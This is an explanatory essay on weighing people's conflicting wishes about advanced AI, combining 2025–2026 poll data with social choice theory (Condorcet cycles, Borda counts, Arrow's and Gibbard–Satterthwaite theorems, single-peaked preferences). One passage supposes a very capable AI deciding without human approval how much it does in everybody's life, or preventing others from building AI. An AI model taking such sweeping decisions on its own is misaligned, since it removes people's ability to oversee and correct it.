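# How an advanced AI could weigh people's conflicting wishes about its place in their lives

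## What exactly do people disagree about?

Advanced AI means, loosely, a computer system that can match or outdo skilled people at most kinds of mental work. Some people would rather nobody built such a system. Others accept that it may exist but want no dealings with it. Many want its help, and some hope it will extend their own bodies or minds. Whoever decides (a government, a company, perhaps one day the AI itself) cannot satisfy all of these people, because some want to use a system that others don't want built.

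Economists and philosophers call the general problem *preference aggregation*, which means turning many people's preferences into one decision or ranking. *Social choice theory* is the mathematical study of rules for doing this. The Marquis de Condorcet worked on it in the 1780s, and the economist Kenneth Arrow gave it its modern form in 1951, mostly with elections and economic policy in mind.

The problem is already practical with AI. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). In December 2026 the company opened its personal agents, which it calls dots, to subscribers who pay $20 a month. A personal agent is software that does tasks for its owner and acts without waiting for a prompt. With permission, a dot can sign in to the owner's accounts on websites, and in the US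 it can pay for things once the owner confirms each purchase. As Hindustan Times' *The keys to your accounts* describes, Muse, a rival agent from Meta, can phone American businesses and talk to whoever answers, even though that person never signed up to deal with it.

### Whether it should exist, and how much it should do

People who argue about AI are often answering two questions. One, the *existence question*, is whether an advanced AI should exist at all. It has one answer for everyone, just as a town either builds a bypass or doesn't. If the town builds one across the fields, even the residents who wanted to keep the fields lose them.

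The *involvement question* is how much an existing AI should do in a given person's life. The answer may differ from person to person. One customer of a hair salon can let an AI agent book her appointment while another phones the salon himself, and both get their hair cut.

The separation isn't clean, though, because one person's choice can affect people who didn't make it. Such an effect is called a *spillover*. The salon's receptionist has to talk to the agent whether or not she likes talking to machines. Resy, an American restaurant-booking platform, has locked out users whose agents kept checking for free tables. One investor's agent had contacted the site hundreds of times an hour, and any table it booked would have been unavailable to people booking by hand. Without spillovers, the involvement question would be a separate, private decision for each person. The larger the spillovers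 are, the more each person's decision resembles the bypass.

Arrow divided people's motives in a similar way. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) explains, he thought preferences depend partly on "tastes" in personal consumption and partly on "values" that concern society. Wanting an agent to handle one's email is mostly a taste, while wanting no advanced AI anywhere is mostly a value, although someone who fears for her own job could want that for private reasons. Arrow included both in a person's ranking without separating them. Other theorists doubt that a wish about how other people live, an *external preference*, deserves the same weight as a wish about one's own life. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, calls such wishes "nosy", and its examples range from paternalism to not wanting strangers to see bomb-building instructions.

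### Four positions

*Opponents* want no advanced AI to exist. *Abstainers* want no contact with it themselves, whatever others do. *Users* want its help but don't want it to change them, and *augmentation seekers* want it to extend their own bodies or minds.

Only the opponents are addressing whether the AI should exist. If they lose, they still have to decide how to live with it, and some of them will end up using it. Usage figures are therefore a poor guide to who holds which position. ChatGPT's weekly users may well include people who would have voted to stop it but log in because their employer expects them to. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preferences by choices alone. Even by that definition, logging in shows only that a person prefers using ChatGPT to not using it in a world that already has it, because nobody gave her the choice of a world without it.

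Some of the positions can coexist more easily than others. Abstainers and users can in principle both get what they want if each group's choices have little effect on the other, but opponents and users can't. The conflict between users and augmentation seekers is less obvious, and arises when, for example, they apply for the same job and one of them has an AI-assisted memory.

One person can also hold different positions for different parts of life. A nurse might accept an AI-controlled implant that gave her sharper hearing than she was born with and let an AI draft her notes at work, but never confide in one as a friend, and want her son's school to teach without it. She would be an augmentation seeker in medicine, a user at work and an abstainer in friendship. Her wish about the school is harder to label. She is abstaining on her son's behalf if she wants only him to sit out, but if she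 wants human teachers alone for the whole class, every other family has to live with the result, and the school faces a small-scale existence question. Polling her on whether she is for or against AI would reveal little about these positions.

### Preferences, rankings and utility

A *preference* is a comparison that a person makes from their own point of view, such as preferring X to Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) contrasts it with the impersonal claim that X is better than Y, which could be true regardless of what anyone wanted. A *ranking* orders all the options from best to worst. To have one, a person must be able to compare every pair (ties are fine), and the comparisons must not form a cycle, such as preferring X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X.

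Real people often fall short of this. Someone who has never thought about linking her memory to a machine may have no view on it. Information or reflection closes some of these gaps, but others may never close, as in the encyclopedia's example of a person who cannot say whether she would prefer the death of two acquaintances or of one friend.

Now take two people. Ruth and Omar share a flat, and Omar wants a voice assistant. They have four options and rank them as follows, with 1 as the best:

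| Option | Ruth | Omar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No assistant | 1 | 4 |
| An assistant in Omar's room only | 2 | 3 |
| An assistant in the shared kitchen | 3 | 1 |
| The same kitchen assistant at twice the price | 4 | 2 |

Under the *Pareto principle*, if everyone prefers one outcome to another, the collective ranking should place it higher. Ruth and Omar both prefer the cheap kitchen assistant to the expensive one, so it should rank higher in their joint ranking. The four options make six pairs, and the flatmates disagree on the other five, so the principle doesn't determine how to rank those. Nor does it settle the existence question if the population includes even one opponent and one user. Any rule that settles such disagreements has to favour some people's preferences over others', and Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule can produce a consistent ranking in every case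 while also meeting a few other modest-looking conditions.

The table shows how Ruth and Omar rank the outcomes, but not how strongly they want each one. Representing that requires *utility*, a number for how much a person wants an outcome. Economists once used the word to mean a quantity of pleasure. Early in the twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody had an accurate way to measure pleasure, and his successors instead started with people's preferences and built the numbers to fit them. The philosopher Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, worked out how to do this with gambles.

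Ruth's best option gets 100 points and her worst gets 0. She then chooses between having the assistant in Omar's room for certain and a lottery that yields her best option with some probability and her worst option otherwise. If she finds the two equally good when the lottery has a 90% chance of winning, the assistant in Omar's room is worth 90 points to her. Suppose the same procedure gives Omar 40 points for that option and 0 for having no assistant.

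Ruth's and Omar's scores alone can't show whether they should move from no assistant to one in Omar's room. The move lowers Ruth's score by 10 points and raises Omar's by 40, but the 0 and the 100 were arbitrary labels, chosen separately for each of them. If all of Ruth's numbers were multiplied by ten, they would represent her preferences equally well, and the move would lower her score by 100 points. Arrow concluded that "it seems to make no sense to add the utility of one individual" to that of another. If he was right, there is no common scale for weighing the wishes of a few people who dread AI against those of a crowd who mildly like it. Many later theorists think he gave up on such comparisons too soon.

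### Disagreeing about facts

How people rank options depends on what they take the options to be. Whether someone prefers wood to bricks depends on whether she wants to light a fire or build a wall, and "advanced AI" is far vaguer than either. An opponent of AI may be picturing a system that escapes human control, while a user may be picturing a good doctor in every home. They might agree about how good or bad each outcome would be and disagree only about which one to expect.

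The two sorts of disagreement call for different treatment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives the example of an expert panel voting on whether a technology is safe. That question has a correct answer, so we can judge a voting rule by how often the panel gets it right. No such test exists for whether Ruth should put up with a microphone in her kitchen. Opponents of AI probably include people of both kinds. Good enough proof of safety would win over someone whose only objection is the risk of catastrophe, but not someone who thinks humans should not share the world with minds cleverer than their own, because her objection isn't about safety.

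Mistakes about facts can undermine even the Pareto principle, which otherwise looks very hard to reject. In the encyclopedia's example, two men both prefer fighting a duel to not fighting, because each overestimates his chance of winning. No single set of odds would make the fight attractive to both, so their unanimity is a bad reason to let them go ahead. Two rival governments that both favour a race to build advanced AI, each because it expects to finish first, would be in much the same position. The encyclopedia suggests that the principle is easier to defend when outcomes are certain, but few choices about advanced AI have certain outcomes.

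### Who is deciding

People in this debate direct the question of how to weigh these wishes to three kinds of decision-maker, which differ in what they can know and do.

One of the three is a public that chooses policy through elections, legislation or a referendum. Only the public has an established claim to decide for other people whether advanced AI should exist, but a country's ban does not stop anyone abroad from building it.

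Another is a developer choosing how its model behaves. Much of this choosing happens in *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which raters see two of the model's answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these picks, and then trains the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) points out that a developer who pools comparisons from people who disagree is already aggregating preferences, in a way that is opaque and may be flawed. An alternative is to write down a list of principles, a "constitution", and have an AI judge answers against it. Somebody still has to choose the principles, and the paper that introduced the method describes its own selection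 as fairly ad hoc.

Conitzer and colleagues would ideally like a developer to consider everyone the system affects, but in practice developers have recruited raters through crowdwork sites and contracting firms. Abstainers are especially likely to be left out, because someone who wants no contact with AI is unlikely to take a job rating its answers. Their wishes are then missing from the data before anyone decides how to weigh them fairly. A developer also has limited power over whether advanced AI exists, since it can decline to build its own model but a competitor may build one anyway.

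The final case is a very capable AI that makes its own choices, with no person approving each one. Current agents are some way from this, at least by design. A dot, for example, needs its owner's confirmation before it pays for anything. An assistant planning a holiday for a family in which one member wants mountains and another wants the beach faces a small, harmless version of the problem. In the full version, the AI would have the power to decide how much it did in everybody's life. By the time it considered whether such an AI should exist, the people opposed to building one would already have lost, though it could still shut itself down or prevent anyone from building another.

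Several well-known arguments make sense only with this third kind of decider. One is that an AI should act on people's *extrapolated preferences*, meaning what they would want with better information and more reflection. A legislature can hardly work that out for millions of people, and a government that overruled voters on such grounds would alarm most of them. Other proposals also require an AI that knows people very well. In some, it measures how strongly every person feels without relying on what they choose to report. In others, a single AI keeps the peace between communities that live under different rules about AI. Arguments about voting rules are about decisions made by the public, and most current research on training is about decisions made by a developer. Fairness between groups and a person's right to refuse contact matter whichever of the three decides.

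## What do people say they want from advanced AI?

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. In a poll that the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC published in October 2026, 64% of US adults called its development "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). When Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults in February of that year, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026).

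"Too fast" is hard to turn into a policy, though, because some people who say it may want a permanent ban, while others may want a year's delay or stricter testing.

### Should anyone build it?

The share of people who choose a ban on stronger AI depends on what the pollster offers instead. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, an American group that polls on AI regulation, asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. One option was a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. According to the institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%.

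Voters can have consistent preferences and still answer this way. Someone who likes standards best, a ban second and no regulation least will choose a ban over no regulation, but standards over a ban. The institute found a similar shift over local data centres. 57% chose to ban them when the alternative was data centres with no AI-specific rules, but only 38% did when the alternative included safety rules and help for displaced workers.

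A poll question about a single proposal hides differences in what people want. In September 2026 the polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely US voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI development until a new regulator had set rules, and permanently ban "superintelligent" systems. Common Dreams, in *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, reported that 25% opposed it. Voters who wanted the pause but not the ban could not support one without the other. That same month CBS News, in *Will AI harm humans?*, summarized its own poll as showing that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

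The best recent comparison that extends beyond the US is a survey Public First ran for Politico in mid-September 2026, with more than 2,000 respondents in each of six countries: Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada, France and the US. Respondents chose between pausing further development because AI is already advanced enough and continuing work on more powerful models because of the benefits. *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*, on the Ukrainian-language site Irtafax, gives the range of results across them.

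| Survey | Restriction | Alternative | Chose restriction | Chose alternative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Policy Institute, US | Ban until proved safe | No regulation | 63% | 17% |
| AI Policy Institute, US | Ban until proved safe | Mandatory standards | 21% | 66% |
| Data for Progress, US | Pause, plus permanent ban on superintelligence | Oppose the bill | 68% | 25% |
| Public First, six countries | Pause | Continue | 45–51% | 31–40% |

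None of these figures shows how many people oppose advanced AI outright. Someone who supports a pause, or a ban that ends once research proves AI safe, may be glad to have the technology later. The same goes for many of the 64% of Americans who didn't want anyone to develop human-level or stronger AI until it was provably safe and controllable. That figure comes from a survey of 2,000 adults in autumn 2025, published as *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such limits. A closer measure is the 30% of Americans who think superhuman AI should never be developed, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. This is still an approximation, since an AI could be advanced without being superhuman.

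People's reasons for worrying about AI also suggest that proof of safety would win over only some doubters. In Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* (2025), 57% of Americans rated AI's risks to society as high. When asked for their main reason, 17% of this group mentioned the difficulty of controlling AI. A larger share, 27%, mentioned the erosion of human abilities and connections, for example that AI makes people lazy, which could happen even if AI were perfectly controllable.

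### Who avoids it and who uses it

About half of US adults (51%) told Pew in February 2026 that they never use chatbots, but not all of them seem firmly opposed. In *Why don't people use chatbots?* (Gottfried et al., 2026), 60% of these non-users gave lack of interest as a major reason, 54% gave worries about their personal information, and 29% gave not knowing how to use a chatbot. This last reason doesn't imply a wish to be left alone. A better sign of firm refusal is that 40% of the non-users, or about a fifth of all US adults, said they were "not at all" likely to start within a year.

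Even people who don't use chatbots may not be avoiding AI. In the same survey, 60% of adults said they read the AI summaries that appear above search results, and another 10% weren't sure whether they did. Since only 49% use chatbots, at least 11% of adults must read the summaries without using a chatbot. Other pollsters asked about AI in general and found fewer non-users. In NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), 38% of 1,090 adults said in November 2025 that they never used AI for personal activities. The Annenberg Public Policy Center classed 195 of its 1,330 respondents as non-users in early 2026. These figures don't measure how many people would choose a life without contact with AI.

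What people want from AI varies a great deal from one part of life to another. In Pew's February survey, 42% of adults used chatbots to search for information and 38% of workers used them at work, but only 20% of adults used them for medical advice, 10% for emotional support and 4% for companionship. Many people also object to uses that others already rely on. *AI Usage* (2026), a YouGov survey of 1,082 US adult citizens that April, found that 54% thought AI should not give medical information, even short of a diagnosis, while 27% thought it should. For financial advice, 39% were in favour and 34% against, but 73% opposed AI recommending how to vote.

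People also distinguish between advice and decisions. Rutgers University reported in *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* that 34% of Americans would let AI assist with hiring decisions without making the final decision, and 26% would let it assist with parole. About three-quarters thought employers should tell workers and job applicants when AI evaluates them, which people would generally need to know in order to refuse.

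*How the World Lives with AI*, which draws on the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project's international Global Dialogues surveys, found that 80.7% of respondents saw AI as a valuable educational tool, but 87.4% feared that children would come to depend on it emotionally. Parents were nonetheless more likely than non-parents to use AI companions themselves (54.5% versus 42.2%).

Those companion figures are far above Pew's 4%, probably in part because the pollsters count different things. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), at Elon University, found that 27% of American adults who use the internet were "AI companion users". It counted anyone who had used a chatbot for social, emotional or personal purposes, so a person who had used one to talk through an argument with her sister could qualify even if she never thought of it as a companion.

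Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries between May and August 2026. In the median country, 33% had used AI as a companion or friend and 68% had asked it for advice, according to Pplware's *Amigos reais ou virtuais?*. Those who used it for company had about 70% higher odds of reporting a high level of loneliness. The researchers could not tell whether lonely people turn to AI, AI affects their social lives, or something else explains both.

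The evidence on augmentation is much weaker. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 65.9% of Americans at least somewhat agreed that using AI in science and technology will "allow humanity to push beyond its current limits". Nearly as many, 64.4%, agreed that it will make it too difficult to say what is human and what is not. These are predictions, so they don't show how many people want augmentation. Researchers could measure that by asking people whether they would choose a particular change for themselves, such as a brain implant that improves memory. They would also have to ask about treatment and enhancement separately, because a patient who wants an implant to restore her speech may not want one to make her smarter.

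### Using it and wanting it slowed

Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told the Associated Press that she regularly uses AI to create assignments. She also wants the government to regulate it and worries about its effects on children. Many people both use AI and have concerns about it. In Pew's survey, 49% of adults used chatbots and 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly. These figures add up to 112%, so at least 12% of adults, or about a quarter of chatbot users, must be in both groups. The real share could be much higher.

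Heavy use doesn't seem to make people optimistic about AI either. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey, 34% of heavy users expected AI's effects to be negative and 23% expected them to be positive. Non-users were more pessimistic, at 46% and 11%.

One explanation is that people judge their own lives and society separately. In October 2026, a poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos found that 50% of Americans thought AI was good for them personally, but only 42% thought it was good for society, as The Pulse of NH reported in *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. These views are consistent, since a teacher can save an hour a day with a chatbot and still think schools were better before her pupils had one.

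### Age, sex and country

Young Americans use AI more than older Americans do, but in several good surveys they like it least. Pew found that 66% of adults under 30 use chatbots, compared with 23% of those 65 and over. Yet 48% of the under-30s expected AI to harm society over the next 20 years, compared with 37% of people aged 50 and over. In the AP-NORC poll, 70% of under-30s said AI is developing too fast, compared with 60% of people aged 60 and over (Pointer, 2026, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*).

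The AI Policy Institute found the reverse. In its survey, 41% of voters aged 18 to 34 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those 65 and over. It recruited volunteers from online panels, whereas Pew and NORC recruit at random, so Pew and NORC's result on age deserves more trust. But the answers also depend on the question. In December 2025, Fox News asked registered voters to choose between careful development and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* lists voters under 30 among the groups more likely to prefer caution. When Fox asked a month later whether the use of AI was moving too quickly, people over 65 were more likely than the young to say yes, according to Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*. Some older voters may think AI is moving too quickly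 but be more worried about falling behind China.

The gap between the sexes is more consistent. Women were more likely than men to favour caution in the first Fox poll and to say AI was spreading too quickly in the second. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 65% of women and 47% of men were more concerned than excited.

Americans' views on AI are a poor guide to views in the rest of the world. Half of Americans told Pew in June 2025 that they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, but concern was lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew studied, according to Faverio and Kikuchi (2026), *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*. In a 2026 YouGov survey, 50% of respondents in Indonesia thought AI companions could improve personal connection and wellbeing, compared with 24% in Japan and 20% in the US, according to The Daily Tribune's *Survey finds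 generational split over AI companions*. Among the young people in Gallup's study, daily use of AI ranged from 20% in the US and Britain to 39% in Brazil. However, Gallup used random samples in only two of its 16 countries, so small differences between countries may mean little. National samples in the Global Dialogues can be very small. One round covered about 1,058 people in 70 countries, according to the Collective Intelligence Project, or about 15 people per country.

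### How much can a survey measure?

Some respondents have no settled opinion until they are asked for one. When Pew asked about the pace of AI, 16% said they weren't sure. The three answers in the AP-NORC poll add up to 99%, so almost nobody was counted as undecided, and 27% called the pace "about right", compared with 19% in Pew's poll. Some of them may have picked that as the least committal answer.

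A middle option can have a larger effect. In the ABC poll, nearly everyone called AI either good or bad for society, with 42% saying good and 57% bad. Pew also offered the answer that the effects would be equally positive and negative, and 31% chose it. Only 16% then gave a positive answer and 40% a negative one. The surveys were eight months apart and Pew asked about the next 20 years, so the wording can't explain the whole difference, but it is hard to believe that so many people had come to view AI more favorably by October.

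Respondents may also be thinking of different things. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Pew asked which technology first came to mind at the mention of AI, about three in ten people named chatbots, while 8% named robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator*. Views on "superintelligence" are even harder to interpret. The Sanders and Casar bill covers systems that both surpass human thinking and resist attempts to shut them down. A voter could support banning those and welcome an equally intelligent system that shut down when told to. In an early 2025 YouGov poll of 2,344 British adults, 60% favoured a ban on "smarter-than-human" AI. That phrase could also describe existing software. One reader commenting on Slashdot's *Most Britons Back Ban on 'Smarter-than-Human' AI Models, Poll Shows* suggested starting with Wolfram Alpha, a website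 that solves integrals faster than any human can.

Many of these surveys took place online, and people who avoid AI because they avoid computers are unlikely to join a web panel. People who avoid AI may therefore be underrepresented in the results, as they probably are among the workers who rate chatbots' answers.

Finally, most of these polls count how many people hold each view without measuring how much each person cares. The ABC poll gave some indication by letting people say "extremely". 17% called AI extremely bad for society and 2% called it extremely good, which suggests the critics feel more strongly. But respondents choose their own meaning for "extremely", much as Ruth's 100 points were only her own. Someone who would give up her career to stop AI and someone who finds it distasteful could both tick "extremely bad" and be counted equally.

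## Can a vote settle it?

Suppose 100 people vote on three options: no advanced AI (N), a limited AI that people can opt into (L), and full involvement, in which AI is part of most of daily life and augmentation is widespread (F).

The 35 opponents prefer N, then L, then F. The 33 users prefer L, then F, then N. The 32 augmentation seekers prefer F, then N, then L. They rank L last because they think a half-augmented society would be the worst outcome.

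| | 35 opponents | 33 users | 32 augmentation seekers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First choice | N | L | F |
| Second choice | L | F | N |
| Third choice | F | N | L |

They could take a majority vote on each pair. N beats L by 67 to 33, because the opponents and the augmentation seekers both prefer it. L beats F by 68 to 32. N should then beat F, but F beats N by 65 to 35. The majority's preferences form a cycle even though each of the 100 people has a consistent ranking. This is called a *Condorcet cycle*, after Condorcet, who described it in 1785.

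Whichever option the group adopts, at least 65 people would have preferred one particular alternative. The order of voting also decides the result. If the group votes on N against L and then puts the winner up against F, F wins. If it starts with L against F, N wins, and if it starts with F against N, L wins. Whoever sets the agenda can therefore make any option win by saving it for the last round.

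### Counting the same ballots differently

Most voting methods produce a winner even when there is a cycle. Under *plurality rule*, everyone votes for one option and the largest total wins, so N wins with 35 votes. The *Borda count* uses each voter's whole ranking. With three options, a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a last place 0. N gets 102 points, L gets 101 and F gets 97, so N wins again, by one point.

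Now somebody proposes a fourth option, L2, which is the same as L except that signing up takes a week longer. Everyone ranks it directly below L. A first place is now worth 3 points, and the scores change as follows:

| Option | Borda score without L2 | Borda score with L2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| N | 102 | 169 |
| L | 101 | 201 |
| L2 | – | 101 |
| F | 97 | 129 |

L wins easily, although nobody has changed their mind about N, L or F, and 67 people still prefer N to L. L gains a point from all 100 people because they all rank it above L2, while N gains a point only from the 67 who rank N above L2. Supporters of L could therefore win the vote just by adding an option like L2 to the ballot.

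Under plurality rule, adding a copy of an option can hurt the original. Conitzer and colleagues imagine a group in which 52% want to eat at a Chinese restaurant and 48% at an Indian one. If someone lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options, they get 26% each and the Indian restaurant wins. AI policies are easy to multiply like this, because each version can have a slightly different age limit or licensing body. A chatbot's answers are also easy to multiply, and the standard way of training on people's comparisons behaves much like a Borda count, according to Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*.

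Some voting methods are less affected by similar options. *Instant runoff* eliminates the option with the fewest first places, moves those ballots to their next choice, and repeats until one option is left. It elects N in the example with or without L2. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) lists it among a few rules that are immune to exact clones, meaning options that every voter ranks next to each other. Real policies are rarely exact clones, since a few voters will care about the week's delay and rank something in between. Delemazure proved that with four or more options, none of these rules is immune to near-clones, however close they are. But this is a worst-case result. In data from Scottish local elections, mini-juries and figure-skating competitions, the closer two candidates were to being clones, the less likely it was that removing one would change the winner.

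Sensible voting methods can disagree, so choosing one doesn't remove the problem. Conitzer and colleagues give a set of 23 ballots on which the Borda count, instant runoff and ranked pairs each elect a different winner.

### Arrow's theorem

Arrow did not test voting methods one at a time. He listed what any acceptable method should do, and asked whether any method could do all of it. In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, he had five conditions:

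- *Unrestricted domain*: the method works whatever rankings people happen to have.
- *Social ordering*: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- *Weak Pareto*: if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two, and not on where they put a third.
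- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no one person whose preferences always become the group's, whatever everyone else wants.

Arrow proved that with three or more options, no method meets all five. Pairwise majority voting fails to produce an ordering, as the cycle showed. The Borda count violates independence. If all 100 people had ranked L2 last instead of directly below L, N would have beaten L by 202 to 201, even though nobody's preference between N and L would have changed.

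*Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Geanakoplos, 2005) shows that any method that meets the other four conditions must have a dictator. The first proof works like this for the 100 voters.

Imagine each person ranks F either first or last. Then the group must also rank F first or last, even if people split 50–50. Suppose instead that the group put N at least level with F, and F at least level with L. Now let everyone move L above N, leaving F where it is. Because F is at one end of every ranking, this changes nobody's preference between F and N or between F and L. By independence, the group still puts N at least level with F and F at least level with L, so it puts N at least level with L. But everyone now prefers L to N, so the group must also prefer L to N, which is a contradiction.

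Next, suppose everyone ranks F last, so the group does too. We then go through the 100 people one by one, moving F from the bottom of each person's ranking to the top. By the end everyone ranks F first, and so does the group. Because the group can never put F in the middle, one person's move must take F from last place to first in the group's ranking. We'll call that person Joan.

Joan controls how the group ranks N and L. Suppose she ranks N first, F second and L third. The people who moved before her keep F at the top, those after her keep it at the bottom, and all 99 rank N and L however they like. Everyone orders N and F as they did just before Joan's move, when the group ranked F last, so the group prefers N to F. Everyone orders F and L as they did just after her move, when the group ranked F first, so the group prefers F to L. The group therefore prefers N to L, even if the other 99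 people all prefer L. By independence, the position of F can't affect this, so the group prefers N to L whenever Joan does.

The same argument with N and L exchanged covers the cases where Joan prefers L. Repeating the whole procedure with L as the option that moves shows that somebody controls the choice between N and F. That person has to be Joan, because her move has already changed how the group ranks N and F. The last pair works the same way, so Joan is a dictator.

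The proof relies mostly on independence, the condition critics most often attack. The mathematician David Gale attacked it in an early review of Arrow's book, reprinted in *Selected Mathematical Reviews* (2022). Suppose two people rank 100 options. The first puts x first and y last, while the second puts y first and x second. It seems reasonable for the pair to rank x above y, since the second person gives up so little. If instead the first person puts y second and the second person puts x last, it seems reasonable to rank y above x. Under independence, the pair must rank x and y the same way in both cases, because in both the first person prefers x to y and the second prefers y to x.

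Gale's objection seems right to me as a matter of fairness, but—

as the political scientist Iain McLean has argued—a method that drops independence is open to "gross manipulability".

### Voting dishonestly

Plurality rule already gives the 100 voters a reason to lie. If everyone votes honestly, N wins, which is the result the users like least. If four of the 33 users vote for F instead of L, F wins with 36 votes to N's 35. The opponents, who like F least, could respond by moving eight of their votes to L, which would then win with 37. The augmentation seekers like L least, and 11 of them could prevent that result by voting for N, which would then win again.

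A single voter can sometimes change the result by misreporting their preferences. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 15 people rank four options using a Borda count, which gives 4 points for first place down to 1 for last, and z beats x by 52 points to 51. If one voter who honestly ranked x second and z third had instead put x first and z last, x would have won by 52 to 51. Borda is said to have answered critics who raised this problem by saying that his scheme was for honest people.

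Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s that the problem is general. Their result covers any voting method that accepts every possible set of rankings, always picks exactly one winner, and allows at least three different options to win. Unless such a method has a dictator, then for some set of rankings, one person can get a result she prefers by misreporting her own.

The theorem doesn't show that people will often do this. To do it, a voter needs to know roughly how others will vote, and for some voting methods the calculation is very hard. But a public vote on AI would follow months of polling, which would give organised groups much of the information they need.

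Neither theorem applies to a choice between two options. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is then the only method that accepts any set of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and lets a changed vote break a tie. Although the existence question sounds like a yes-or-no matter, voters still have to guess what a "yes" would lead to. They reject advanced AI by 67 to 33 if they expect L, but approve it by 65 to 35 if they expect F.

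Suppose the augmentation seekers vote "yes" hoping to get F. Advanced AI wins its referendum, the group then votes on how much of it to have, and L beats F by 68 to 32. The augmentation seekers have helped bring about the result they wanted least. According to Stanford's chapter on aggregation, people can safely vote on issues one at a time only if their preferences are *separable*, meaning that whether someone wants one thing doesn't depend on what else comes with it. The augmentation seekers' preferences aren't separable, because they want AI to exist only if augmentation comes with it.

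### If opinions lie on a line

The best-known way around Arrow's theorem came from the economist Duncan Black in 1948. Suppose the options have a natural order, such as N, L, F, from least AI to most. A person's preferences are *single-peaked* if she has a favourite option and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction. Black proved that if everyone's preferences are single-peaked along the same order and the number of voters is odd, majority voting can't produce a cycle. The winner is the favourite of the *median voter*, the person in the middle when voters are lined up by their favourite options.

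The opponents and users in the example already fit this pattern. The augmentation seekers don't, because they put L last even though it lies between the other two. If all 32 ranked F, L, N instead, L would beat N by 65 to 35 and F by 68 to 32. (The number of voters is even, but the two in the middle both favour L, so the result still holds.)

Everyone whose favourite is L or F prefers L to N, and everyone whose favourite is L or N prefers L to F. Each group is a majority, so L would beat either alternative in a head-to-head vote. But single-peaked opinions only help if the voting method makes use of them. Plurality rule would still elect N with 35 votes, although the other 65 people would now rank it last.

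Some voting rules can remove the incentive to lie. Conitzer and colleagues describe three people whose honest ratings of a chatbot's answer are 3, 6 and 6. If the group uses the average, the first person can lower the result from 5 to 4, closer to what she wants, by reporting 0 instead of 3. If it uses the median, the result is 6 whether she lies or not. A group could also use the median to set the amount of AI in a shared school, provided each member has one preferred level and likes other levels less the further they are from it.

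Cycles appear to be uncommon in real elections. Foley and Maskin (2025) cite a study of 185 American ranked-choice elections between 2002 and 2022 in which nobody won a majority of first choices. In all but two, one candidate would have beaten every other head to head. The same was true of all but one of 155 comparable elections in New South Wales. Foley and Maskin attribute this largely to voters and candidates lining up politically from left to right. They note that the two American exceptions were a city council race and a school board race, where party matters less.

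The polls don't show whether views on AI line up from less to more in the same way. In AI Policy Institute polling, likely voters preferred safety standards to a ban, and a ban to no regulation. Those results fit a single line with standards in the middle, but they also fit a cycle in which a majority would prefer no regulation to standards. To test for a single line, pollsters would need respondents' full rankings of several options.

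One line may not be enough. Someone may think that everybody should have memory implants or nobody should, because if only some people had them, it would be unfair to the rest. She would rank the middle option last, like the augmentation seekers in the example. Reordering the options can't make everyone's preferences in that example single-peaked, because N, L and F are each somebody's last choice, and a person with single-peaked preferences never ranks the middle of three options last.

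People may also care about several things at once, such as how capable an AI is, who controls it and whether it alters bodies. A voter might accept a very powerful system under public control but reject a weaker one owned by a single company. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, point out that Black's result does not extend to options that differ in more than one dimension. As a partial replacement, they show that under certain conditions no rival can defeat the average voter's favourite if a challenger needs a 64% majority to win.

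In the 100-person example, every option loses to another by at least 65 to 35, so requiring a 64% majority wouldn't break the cycle. A supermajority rule also needs a default for when no option reaches the threshold. Opponents would want the default to be no advanced AI, while a company already building one would want the default to be continuing.

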